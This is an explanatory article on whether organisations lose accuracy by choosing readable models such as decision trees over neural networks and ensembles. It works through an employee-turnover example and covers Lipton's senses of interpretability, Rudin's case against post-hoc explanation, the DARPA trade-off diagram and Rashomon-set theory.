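# Choosing decision trees over neural networks in organisations: the trade-off between accuracy and explainability

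## The models and what it means to understand them

Many organisations use tables of records about people to predict what those people will do. A bank estimates which borrowers will default, a hospital which patients will need care, and a personnel department which employees will resign. The machine-learning models that can make these predictions differ greatly in how easily a person can follow them. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a sequence of yes-or-no questions that may fit on a page. A neural network passes the same data through layers of arithmetic with thousands of numerical weights. Many people believe that the network is more accurate, and that an organisation choosing the tree therefore accepts more mistakes in exchange for clarity. Whether this trade-off exists, and how large it is, depends partly on how the models work and partly on what it means to understand one.

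A personnel department might want to predict voluntary turnover (employees leaving by choice). Its data are tabular, with one row per employee and one column per variable, such as commuting time, overtime, salary and years of service. The last column records whether the employee left within the year. An algorithm uses the rows from past years to produce a model. The department then applies the model to current staff, whose last column is still blank.

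### Growing a decision tree

Suppose the table holds 100 employees, of whom 20 left. The algorithm starts with all 100 in one group and searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates leavers from stayers. It scores how mixed a group is, commonly using Gini impurity, the probability that two random draws from the group give one leaver and one stayer. If a share p of the group left, the impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². A group in which everyone stayed scores 0, and an even mixture scores 0.5, the maximum. The full group of 100 scores 1 − 0.04 − 0.64 = 0.32.

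Now the algorithm tries splitting the employees by whether they have a long commute. Of the 10 who do, 8 left, as did 12 of the other 90. The group of 10 has an impurity of 0.32 and the group of 90 about 0.23. Weighted by size, the average is 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.23, or about 0.24, down from 0.32 before the split. If the company had two offices of 50 people each, with 12 leavers in one and 8 in the other, splitting by office would lower the impurity only to about 0.317. The algorithm tries every variable and every possible cut-off, keeps the split that lowers impurity most, and repeats the search inside each of the two new groups.

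Suppose the best question for the 90 people with shorter commutes is whether they regularly work overtime. Of the 15 who do, 9 left, compared with 3 of the other 75. The tree now has three end points, called leaves, and the share of leavers in each leaf is the predicted risk of leaving for anyone in that leaf.

| Leaf | Employees | Left | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long commute | 10 | 8 | 80% |
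| Shorter commute, regular overtime | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Shorter commute, no regular overtime | 75 | 3 | 4% |

The algorithm could keep splitting until every leaf held one person. That tree would fit these 100 people perfectly but predict new cases badly, because most of its questions would reflect accidents of the sample. Analysts therefore limit the tree's depth or set a minimum leaf size. Another weakness of the standard algorithm is that it is greedy. It takes the best split available at each step and never checks whether a worse first question would have led to a better tree overall. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes newer algorithms that search for a provably optimal small tree and tend to need fewer questions than the greedy method.

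### Forests, boosting, networks and additive models

Removing a few employees from the table may change a single tree's first question and everything beneath it. A random forest reduces this sensitivity by growing many trees and pooling their predictions. The algorithm grows each tree from a fresh random sample of rows, in which some employees appear more than once and others not at all. In the version that the statistician Leo Breiman set out, it also considers only a random selection of variables at each split, so that commuting time cannot dominate every tree. To classify a new employee, each tree in the original definition casts one vote for "leaves" or "stays", but many current programs average the trees' predicted risks instead. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) showed that the forest's error depends on how good the individual trees are and how far their errors coincide, so a forest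 of near-identical trees would gain almost nothing over one tree.

Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but it grows them one after another. In its simplest form, the algorithm starts by predicting the average risk for everyone, here 20%. That prediction is too low by 0.8 for each person who left and too high by 0.2 for each who stayed. The algorithm grows a small tree to predict these errors. The average error among the ten long commuters is +0.6, and the algorithm adds only a fraction of that, perhaps a tenth, to their predicted risk, raising it from 20% to 26%. It then calculates the remaining errors, grows another small tree to predict them, and continues for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

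A neural network makes predictions using weighted sums rather than a series of questions. Each unit in its first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and a final unit converts the last sum into a probability. The weights start as random numbers. During training, the algorithm compares predictions with outcomes, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the total error, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. Even a small network, with 30 input variables and two layers of 64 units, has 6,209 numbers to set in this way. The non-linear functions prevent the layers from being equivalent to a single weighted sum, so the network can represent curves, thresholds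 and combinations of variables that no one specified beforehand.

Between the tree and the network stands the generalised additive model, or GAM. It gives each variable its own curve and adds the curves up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(commute) + f₂(overtime) + f₃(years of service) + …

Here p is the probability of leaving, b is a constant, and the logarithm of the odds on the left keeps p between 0 and 1. Suppose b is −1.4, which alone gives a risk of about 20%. One employee's long commute adds 1.5, ten years of service subtract 0.8, and the other curves contribute nothing. The sum is −0.7, which gives a risk of about 33%. Anyone can plot f₁ and see at what commuting time the risk begins to climb.

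The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves by gradient boosting. It takes the variables in turn. For each one, it fits a tiny tree to the model's current errors using only that variable, then adds a small fraction of the tree's predictions to the model. After thousands of rounds, the trees for commuting time, for example, add up to one step-shaped curve. An EBM may also include a few terms for pairs of variables, such as overtime and salary, which an analyst can plot as a coloured grid.

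### An interpretable model and an explained one

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its structure. The alternative is to train a black box and then use a separate method to explain its predictions, which is called post-hoc explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. By that definition, a three-leaf tree is a black box if a vendor sells its scores but keeps the tree's questions secret.

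Two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, come up often. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME as fitting a simple linear model that imitates the black box near one case, then presenting that model's weights as the reasons. SHAP divides a prediction among the input variables using a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. For one employee, it might attribute 12 percentage points of extra risk to overtime and 5 to salary.

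Explaining an opaque model after the fact is attractive because, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an organisation can do so without giving up any predictive performance. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be wholly right, since one that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the original model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which those are. Even if it matched every prediction, it could misdescribe how the model works, because it may rely on different variables.

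Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS appears to be non-linear. It may not depend on race beyond those correlations, and a linear imitation could not show whether it does. A viewpoint article, *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, points to another problem, which is that post-hoc explainers systematically disagree when given the same case and the same model.

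*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, how well the model fits the world, from descriptive accuracy, how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. With a small tree, descriptive accuracy is almost automatically high, and any loss is likely to be in predictive accuracy. A post-hoc method leaves the model's predictions unchanged but may describe the model inaccurately. The personnel manager who reads "overtime" as the reason for a high score can therefore be misled by a tree that fits the workforce poorly or by a post-hoc explanation that fits the model poorly.

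Researchers do not agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) tabulates the definitions in thirteen publications, some of which treat the terms as synonyms and others as opposites. It is safest to use "interpretable" to describe a model's structure, and "explainability" to mean how far the people concerned can understand, by whatever means, why the model made a given prediction.

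### Three senses in which a model can be readable

Lipton argued that even "interpretable" covers several distinct ideas, and separated three of them.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input data and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. How long is reasonable is a matter of judgement, but human capacity does not vary enough for a very large model to qualify. Rudin cites the old psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

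Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as with a tree node labelled "commutes for more than an hour". A model fails this test if its inputs are obscure, for instance if an analyst has compressed forty survey answers into three unnamed scores. Parameters that are easy to read can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

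Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge on a single best solution, even with unseen data. They have no such guarantee for deep networks, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks (2020)*, a survey, lists the lack of a unique solution as a weakness. Other authors use the term more loosely. Billa and colleagues apply it to models whose route from input to output can be examined mathematically. Their definition describes the finished model rather than its training, and this difference matters for forests.

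Using Lipton's definitions, the models line up roughly as follows.

| Model | Can a person run it by hand? | Can a person read its parts? | Is its training open to analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep decision tree | One path, but not the whole | Yes, node by node | Yes |
| GAM with few variables | Yes, with a calculator | Yes, curve by curve | Largely |
| EBM with many variables | Hardly | Yes, curve by curve | Largely |
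| Random forest | No | Single nodes only | Disputed |
| Gradient boosting | No | Single nodes only | Disputed |
| Neural network | Only if tiny | No | No |

How easily a person can understand a tree depends largely on its size. A tree with three levels of questions has at most 8 leaves, while one with ten levels can have 1,024. An employee's path through the deeper tree is still at most ten questions long, which is why Lipton suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The path is enough to explain why one person received a high score, but a works council that wants to know how the company scores everybody needs the whole tree.

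No family of models is automatically readable. Lipton thought that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms (2018)* likewise avoids calling trees and linear regressions always simulatable or networks never simulatable, though it treats the GAM as mostly decomposable. For their benchmark, Billa and colleagues capped the depth of their decision trees so that the trees would remain simulatable.

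A model can also be transparent in one sense but not another. By Lipton's definitions, a network of four or five units is simulatable, because a clerk could run it with pencil and paper, but it is not algorithmically transparent, because its training is not guaranteed to find the best weights. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define the senses differently, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

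### Why a forest is not readable as a tree is

Random forests cause most of the confusion, because people assume that a forest is interpretable if a single decision tree is. For example, *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering (2023)* lists random forests with linear regression and decision trees as inherently interpretable models.

Running a random forest by hand would be possible but slow. Weka's *RandomForest*, a widely used program, grows 100 trees by default. If a typical path has ten questions, a single prediction takes a thousand answers and then a count of the votes. A person who did this might find that 63 trees had voted "leaves" and 37 "stays", but would still have no reason to give the employee. One tree may have split commuting time at 40 minutes, another at 55, and a third may have used salary instead because the random selection of variables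 left commuting out. Each path gives the reason for one tree's vote, and the forest's prediction combines votes that have different reasons.

Keeping each tree small does not make the combined model easy to read. A hundred trees, each three questions deep, are easy to read individually but have up to 800 leaves in total. Making the trees more alike would help the reader, but it would defeat the purpose of combining them, because the method relies on the trees making different errors.

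A person can understand an EBM even though it may contain thousands of trees, so the number of trees is not decisive. Apart from the few two-variable terms, each tree uses only one variable, and all the trees for the same variable merge into one curve that a person can look at. The trees in an ordinary forest cannot be merged this way because each one mixes many variables along each path.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues conclude that combining trees destroys every transparent property, so tree ensembles fail all three of their tests. They are plainly right about simulatability. They are also right in substance about decomposability, because the nodes remain legible but each node or tree accounts for only a small part of the result. Their judgement on training seems too harsh if one follows Lipton, since the procedure for building a forest is short and Breiman proved that its error converges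 to a limit as the number of trees grows. An analyst can therefore understand very well how a forest was built without knowing why it flagged a given employee.

Even Breiman, a proponent of forests, did not claim that they were readable. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but rated them good, not great, as predictors, and gave forests an A+ for prediction. A forest does provide a ranking of variables by importance, which may be where its reputation for clarity comes from. The ranking might put overtime first and commuting second. It is a post-hoc explanation, a summary computed from the trained forest, and the personnel department cannot use it to find out whether a particular person's overtime raised or lowered that person's score.

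### Measuring how well a model predicts

An analyst needs a measure of performance to say that one model is better than another, and the usual measures can rank the same models differently. If the department uses the earlier three-leaf tree to flag everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, it flags the 10 long commuters and the 15 people who work regular overtime. Of these 25 people, 17 left and 8 stayed. Of the 75 it did not flag, 3 left and 72 stayed.

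Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, 17 + 72 out of 100, or 89%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, 17 out of 25, or 68%. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, 17 of the 20 leavers, or 85%. A rule that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 80% and a recall of zero, so accuracy is misleading when leavers are rare.

Precision and recall move in opposite directions as the department changes the threshold. If it flags only people with a risk above 70%, the overtime group drops out, precision rises to 80%, and recall falls to 40%. Which threshold is better depends on the consequences of errors, which no measure includes. A department that plans a friendly conversation with each flagged person may accept more false alarms than one that plans to pay retention bonuses.

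AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen leaver above a randomly chosen stayer, with ties counting as half. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The tree ranks the leaver higher in 1,272 of them and gives both people the same risk in 286, so the AUC is (1,272 + 143) / 1,600, about 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A tree with three leaves can produce only three different risks and gets only half credit for each tie, whereas a forest or a network can give nearly every employee a separate score. That finer ranking can raise a model's AUC even when its yes-or-no predictions are no better.

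These figures overstate the tree's performance because they come from the same 100 people whose data the algorithm used to build it. In a fair test, the analyst sets some rows aside before training and measures performance only on those. This matters most for flexible models, which can come close to memorising the rows they were trained on.

### The trade-off diagram and its origin

The belief that readable models predict worse is drawn as a chart with performance on the vertical axis, explainability on the horizontal axis, and the families of models along a falling line. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, combined the versions in the literature into a single scheme. In it, deep neural networks are at the top left, with the best performance and the least explainability. Ensembles such as random forests come next,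 followed by support vector machines (which separate two classes by the widest possible margin), decision trees, and linear regression at the bottom right.

The best-known version of the diagram comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which used it to present its explainable AI programme. DARPA called for proposals in 2016, and work began in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha described an apparent "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable and decision trees the reverse. They called their diagram a notional graph, since nobody had measured the position of the points, and Gunning's slides also mark the explainability axis "notional". One copy adds a region labelled "New Approach" for the techniques DARPA hoped to fund, which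 suggests that the diagram was meant to show prospective researchers a gap to fill.

Rudin reprinted the diagram in order to attack it. No data generated it, the axes have no units, and a reader cannot tell which algorithms or which dataset the points represent. Rudin asks whether anyone would think it fair to set a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 against a deep network from 2018 and draw a conclusion about interpretable models in general. The picture also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas analysts in practice look at a first model, find errors in the data or think of better variables, and train again. A readable model can make that second round more productive. (Herm and colleagues list Rudin's article among the sources of the trade-off scheme, a sign of how readily the image travels without the argument around it.)

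The history of the axes is another reason for caution. Herm and colleagues trace the idea to theoretical statistics, where a 2013 textbook by James and colleagues described a trade-off between interpretability and flexibility, the range of shapes a model can fit. Later authors replaced flexibility with accuracy, but a very flexible model trained on a few hundred personnel records may fit random quirks in them and predict less accurately than a less flexible one. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who drew their own "tentative" curve after Gunning's, accept that a more complex model is not necessarily more accurate. They expect the trade-off to appear when the true relationship is complicated and the data cover it widely and are plentiful enough to train a complex model.

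The diagram has some value as a summary of expert opinion, and Herm and colleagues found that the published versions closely agree on the order of the main model families. But they describe the classifications as subjective, and they observed that researchers kept citing them as motivation although no one had tested them against real applications or users. When Herm and colleagues tested them, users' ratings of explainability did not follow the curve.

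## Theory: when a simple model can match a complex one

Nobody plotted data to make the trade-off diagram, but a short mathematical argument supports the belief behind it. Suppose an analyst may choose any model from a large class H, and the works council then asks for one that people can read. The readable models form a smaller class, H_I, inside H. Let R(h) be the true error of a model h, meaning the share of all future cases that it would get wrong. Then

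min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

because the analyst could already have picked any of the readable models before the council stepped in. The restriction may rule out the best model, and it cannot create a better one.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) builds a formal analysis on this inequality. It treats the demand for interpretability as a constraint on learning and leaves the term undefined, so its results hold for any definition that lets someone decide whether a model is readable without looking at the training data. Because the two sides of the inequality can be equal, requiring interpretability need not reduce accuracy. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

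### What changes when data are limited

The inequality compares the best model in each class, but analysts don't have those models. They pick the model that best fits a finite table of data. The true error of that model has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, including errors on cases that nobody could predict from the available columns. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a different model because the sample is limited.

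A larger class of models can only lower the approximation error. For example, the best small tree for predicting resignations might have a true error of 14%, and the best large network 12%. But a larger class usually raises the estimation error, because it has more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

| | Small tree | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best model in the class | 14% | 12% |
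| Estimation error with 500 records | 2 points | 6 points |
| Total with 500 records | 16% | 18% |
| Estimation error with 50,000 records | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Total with 50,000 records | 14.2% | 12.6% |

The firm with 500 records does better with the tree, and the firm with 50,000 does better with the network. The figures are invented, but the estimation errors shrink at the rate learning theory gives in general. Estimation error is at most proportional to √((d + log(1/δ)) / m), where m is the number of records, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and d is the VC dimension of the class of models. A hundred times as many records therefore cut the bound to a tenth. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, and is defined as the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way.

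These are worst-case bounds, and a flexible model may do much better than its bound on a particular dataset. Dziugaite and colleagues also describe when the larger class performs better even with moderate data. If its best model makes almost no errors, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to d/m instead of √(d/m). Ignoring constants, a class with d = 100 and 10,000 records then has an estimation error of about 0.01, compared with about 0.05 for a simpler class with d = 25 that cannot fit the problem well. They conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur, depending on the problem and the amount of data.

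### What a tree, a line and a curve can represent

Approximation error depends on whether the form of the model suits the pattern in the data. For example, a company might have 100 employees who each work days or nights and prefer days or nights, with 25 people in each of the four combinations. Those whose shift does not match their preference leave. This pattern is an exclusive-or, because a person leaves if exactly one of "works nights" and "prefers nights" is true.

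Suppose 100 employees fall into four groups of 25, according to whether they work nights and whether they prefer nights, and the people who leave are those whose shift and preference don't match. A linear model cannot represent this pattern. It gives each person a score, b + w₁ × (works nights) + w₂ × (prefers nights), and predicts that people above some threshold will leave. The two mismatched groups score b + w₁ and b + w₂, and the two matched groups score b and b + w₁ + w₂. Each pair adds up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, so the mismatched groups cannot both be above the threshold while the matched groups are both below it. The best linear model therefore gets one group of 25 wrong. A GAM with one curve per variable fails for the same reason, although an EBM with a term for the pair would succeed. A tree with two levels, which splits on shift and then on preference, classifies all 100 people correctly.

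A neural network has the advantage when the outcome changes smoothly. Suppose the outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1 as one variable goes from 0 to 1. A tree gives everybody in a leaf the same prediction, so it approximates the slope with a staircase. With k equal steps, the best prediction on each step is the midpoint of the outcome's range there, and the largest error is half a step, or 1/(2k). Ten leaves give an error of at most 0.05, which may be good enough.

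When the outcome is the sum of five such slopes, one for each of five variables, a tree needs 10⁵ = 100,000 leaves to treat each variable as finely as before, because it must have a leaf for every combination of the variables' ten steps. No tree with fewer leaves can keep the largest error as low, wherever it places its cuts. A GAM needs only five curves, or 50 numbers if each curve is a ten-step staircase. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) includes in a table the general result from approximation theory that the error of a staircase model with N steps in d dimensions shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). With five variables, halving the error takes 32 times as many leaves.

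So an analyst who finds one family of readable models inaccurate has learned little about the others. Five curves may predict well where a small tree fails, and on other problems a tree with four leaves may be perfect when the curves fail. A manager who asks for a tree that fits on one page is asking for sparsity, which can still reduce accuracy. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they accept that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models.

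### Greedy and optimal trees

The shift example also shows a weakness in the usual way of growing trees. Half of the 100 employees leave, so the Gini impurity at the start is 0.5. If the algorithm splits by shift, half of each group leaves, and the impurity is still 0.5. The same happens if it splits by preference. Each split reduces impurity only after the other has been made, so a greedy algorithm, which evaluates one split at a time, finds no benefit in either.

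Suppose the table also records which of two offices each person works in, and by chance 27 of 50 people leave in one office and 23 of 50 in the other. Splitting by office lowers the impurity to about 0.497. The greedy algorithm chooses that split because no other split lowers it, and a tree limited to two levels then has room for only one more question within each office. The resulting tree is little better than guessing, although a perfect two-level tree exists.

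An optimal method scores whole trees instead of single splits. Rudin states the task as finding the tree that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the amount of training error that the analyst would accept to have one leaf fewer. With λ = 0.01, the correct tree scores 0 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. A single split by office misclassifies 46 people and scores 0.46 + 0.02 = 0.48.

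Checking every possible tree would take too long, so these methods rely on proofs that rule out large groups of trees at once. Once the search has found the tree that scores 0.04, for example, it can ignore every tree with five or more leaves, since the penalty alone would be at least 0.05. CORELS, an algorithm from Rudin's group that builds ordered lists of if-then rules, combines bounds like this one with fast data structures. In under a minute, it found a provably optimal list for a Florida dataset on repeat offending.

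A poor result is easier to interpret when the tree is known to be optimal. If a greedy tree with eight leaves predicts badly, either no good tree of that size exists or the algorithm missed it, and the analyst cannot tell which. An optimal search rules out the second explanation for the training data. It does not guarantee that the tree will predict new cases well, and the gain over greedy trees on real datasets may be small. Rudin notes that one company's optimal-tree software, as reported in 2017, often did no better than CART, the greedy algorithm that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984.

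Finding a readable model can be harder than finding an unreadable one that makes the same predictions. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn these rules in general if it must give its answer in that form. An efficient algorithm can learn them if it may instead write its answer as a chain of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is an "or" of three conditions. With 30 yes-or-no variables there are 216,000 possible clauses, so the chain may be far too long to read. The guarantee for the chain also requires more data, because the number of records needed grows with the cube of the number of variables, while for the readable form it grows in proportion to the number of variables.

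In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) propose a way to measure how much accuracy is lost on a given dataset when a model has to be easy to read. They treat a model as a series of steps that a reader takes in one at a time, such as the splits of a tree or the coefficients of a linear formula. The analyst chooses a measure of how hard the series is to follow, then finds the lowest error achievable at each level of difficulty. The resulting curve is the price of interpretability. Unlike the curve in DARPA's diagram, it has units and is calculated for a particular dataset.

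How much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model depends on how interpretability is measured, as their example of predicting children's ages from height and weight shows. The best formula using both variables has a mean squared error of 0.25. Its height term alone, however, is a poor model, with an error of 1.13. A greedy procedure first picks the best formula using height alone, with an error of 0.42, and then adds weight without revising the first step, which reduces the error only to 0.39. Someone who counts terms will prefer the first formula, while someone who wants each step to make sense when it appears may prefer the greedy one despite its larger error.

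### Breiman's case for prediction

The best-known argument that accuracy requires complexity comes from Breiman's 2001 article on the "two cultures" of statistics. One culture assumed that a data model, often a linear or logistic regression, described the process that produced the outcome, and drew conclusions from the model's coefficients. The other used algorithmic models, such as random forests and neural networks, without trying to describe that process, and judged them by how well they predicted new cases.

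Breiman wanted statisticians to put prediction first because a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to anything else. Many published articles treated a statistically significant coefficient as a finding, with little check on whether the model fitted the data. Even when the fit was good, two statisticians could reach different conclusions about the mechanism, because different models of the same data could pass the standard tests. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

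The article also described an "Occam dilemma", a conflict between simplicity and accuracy, and stated that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that this is hard to reconcile with the Rashomon effect. If many different models predict about equally well, some of them are likely to be interpretable. Rudin adds that Breiman was comparing forests with linear models and CART trees. The B that Breiman gave trees for prediction therefore applied to CART, which may have missed a better tree.

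Bruce Hoadley, a commentator who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had raised a similar objection at the time. He reported that all the models using 27 to 36 applicant characteristics performed the same on test data. A scorecard, which adds up points for each characteristic, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception, whereas Rudin considers it the norm. One company's experience is too little evidence to show who is right, and researchers have since tried to work out when to expect such results.

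### The Rashomon set

To study the effect formally, Semenova, Rudin and Parr define the Rashomon set of a class F as

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest such error, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model misclassifies 11% of the training cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies 12% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

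The argument is that the more good models a complex class contains, the more likely a simpler class within it is to include one. It starts with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models, of which 1% are good. A random sample of 526 then gives at least a 99% chance that the best simple model will perform almost as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models for the same guarantee.

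Readable models are not a random sample of the larger class, as the authors acknowledge, and could all lie in a part of it where no model predicts well, like linear models in the shift example. Another theorem therefore replaces the assumption of random sampling with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model that makes similar predictions, and a small change in predictions must cause only a small change in the loss (the measure of error). If both hold, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models, at least one for each separate region of a certain size that fits inside the set.

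The proof is sound, but much of its conclusion follows directly from the first condition. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, then so does the best one, and the trade-off is already small. The condition therefore assumes an answer to what the department wants to know, which is whether small trees come close to good forests on a particular personnel table. According to the paper, most of its conditions are hard to verify in practice.

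They also looked for the pattern in 38 public classification datasets. On each they trained logistic regression, CART, random forests, gradient boosting and support vector machines, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling trees seven levels deep, with θ set at 5 percentage points. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about 5% of one another. Even a large ratio meant that only about one possible tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰ was good. The algorithms sometimes also performed alike when the ratio was small.

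The paper's practical advice is to run several standard algorithms first. If they score about the same, it is probably worth searching for a readable model. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a gap of 5 points is wide. A bank that could cut its error rate from 12% to 8% would not regard the two models as equally good.

### Noise in the outcomes

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that noise is part of the reason so many good models exist. Noise here means chance in the outcome itself. For example, whether someone resigns this year depends partly on whether a friend mentions a vacancy, which isn't recorded in the data.

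Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of employees, and each outcome then has a 20% chance of being reversed at random. The model is now wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases. If each error counts as 1 and each correct prediction as 0, the variance of that score rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. Higher variance makes performance on a limited sample a less reliable guide to performance on new cases. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice that the complicated ones perform worse than expected, and will turn to simpler ones. A larger share of these simpler models are close to the best in their class, which makes it easier to find an even simpler one.

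The evidence for this path is stronger at some steps than at others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise raises the variance of the loss | Proof for random reversals and several other kinds of noise |
| Higher variance makes training results less reliable | An upper limit on the discrepancy that rises with variance |
| Analysts choose simpler models | On four datasets, the best tree depth fell as the researchers added noise |
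| A larger share of a simpler class is good | Proof for full trees under two assumptions, and measurements on 19 datasets |

The assumptions in the last row are that the leaves of every good tree classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that the dataset contains enough useless variables. The paper also reports experiments in which noise was added directly to 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. It states that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the result as one large set that can contain models of very different complexity.

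Rudin reports a case that fits this account. Starting in 2007, the team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records dating from as early as the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem.

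Noise makes a simple model competitive only if a simple model can come close to the true pattern. Rudin states this condition, but also argues that neural networks have made no impression on many noisy problems "because they can't", which is a stronger claim than the theory supports. For example, an outcome might depend on whether the number of yeses among ten independent yes-or-no variables is odd, with each variable equally likely to be yes or no and chance reversing the outcome in 20% of cases. The best model is then right 80% of the time, while a tree that asks at most nine questions about each case is right only half the time. Hardly any personnel data will follow such a pattern.

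The amount of data also matters. Noise harms complex models by increasing their estimation error, but more records reduce that error. This argument for simple models is therefore stronger for a company with 800 employees than for a bank with ten million loans, even if both predict equally uncertain events.

### Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation

If a readable model of similar accuracy often exists, an organisation has less reason to train a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin argued in 2018 that organisations should never take this approach for high-stakes decisions. Her main reason was that some post-hoc explanations are bound to be wrong, so a prisoner or loan applicant has no good reason to trust either their own explanation or the model.

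Other parts of the argument would apply even if the explanations were accurate. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must combine the two themselves, and some may not know that the score omits it. COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. When a black box with an explainer gives odd results, analysts have to check two models instead of one.

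Rudin suggested a rule against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is too broad if it covers every partial explanation. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) defines an explanation of a single decision that is faithful to the model without revealing all of it. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with an income below $5,000. It could tell a rejected 19-year-old that it rejects people aged 20 or younger with an income below $5,000. That is true of the model and covers the applicant's case, but it does not disclose the full rule. This does little to defend LIME or SHAP, because the method starts from the actual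 rule that produced the decision, and an imitation of a black box does not have that rule.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that a readable model is not always an option, because an organisation may already depend on an old or inaccessible system to which only a post-hoc method can be added. It also suggests that explainers tailored to a particular black box might overcome the poor fidelity of general-purpose ones. The point about existing systems is fair, but it gives no reason to choose a black box for a new system. Tailoring might reduce the number of wrong explanations, but the person affected would still need some way to know whether theirs was wrong.

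The quality of an explanation also depends on the model it describes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) acknowledges many negative results, but it also reports findings that explanations of image classifiers, which are often noisy, tend to make more sense if training has made the classifier robust to small changes in its input. These findings weaken any claim that post-hoc explanation is hopeless in general. They also support part of Rudin's case, because the analyst gets a better explanation by restricting the model.

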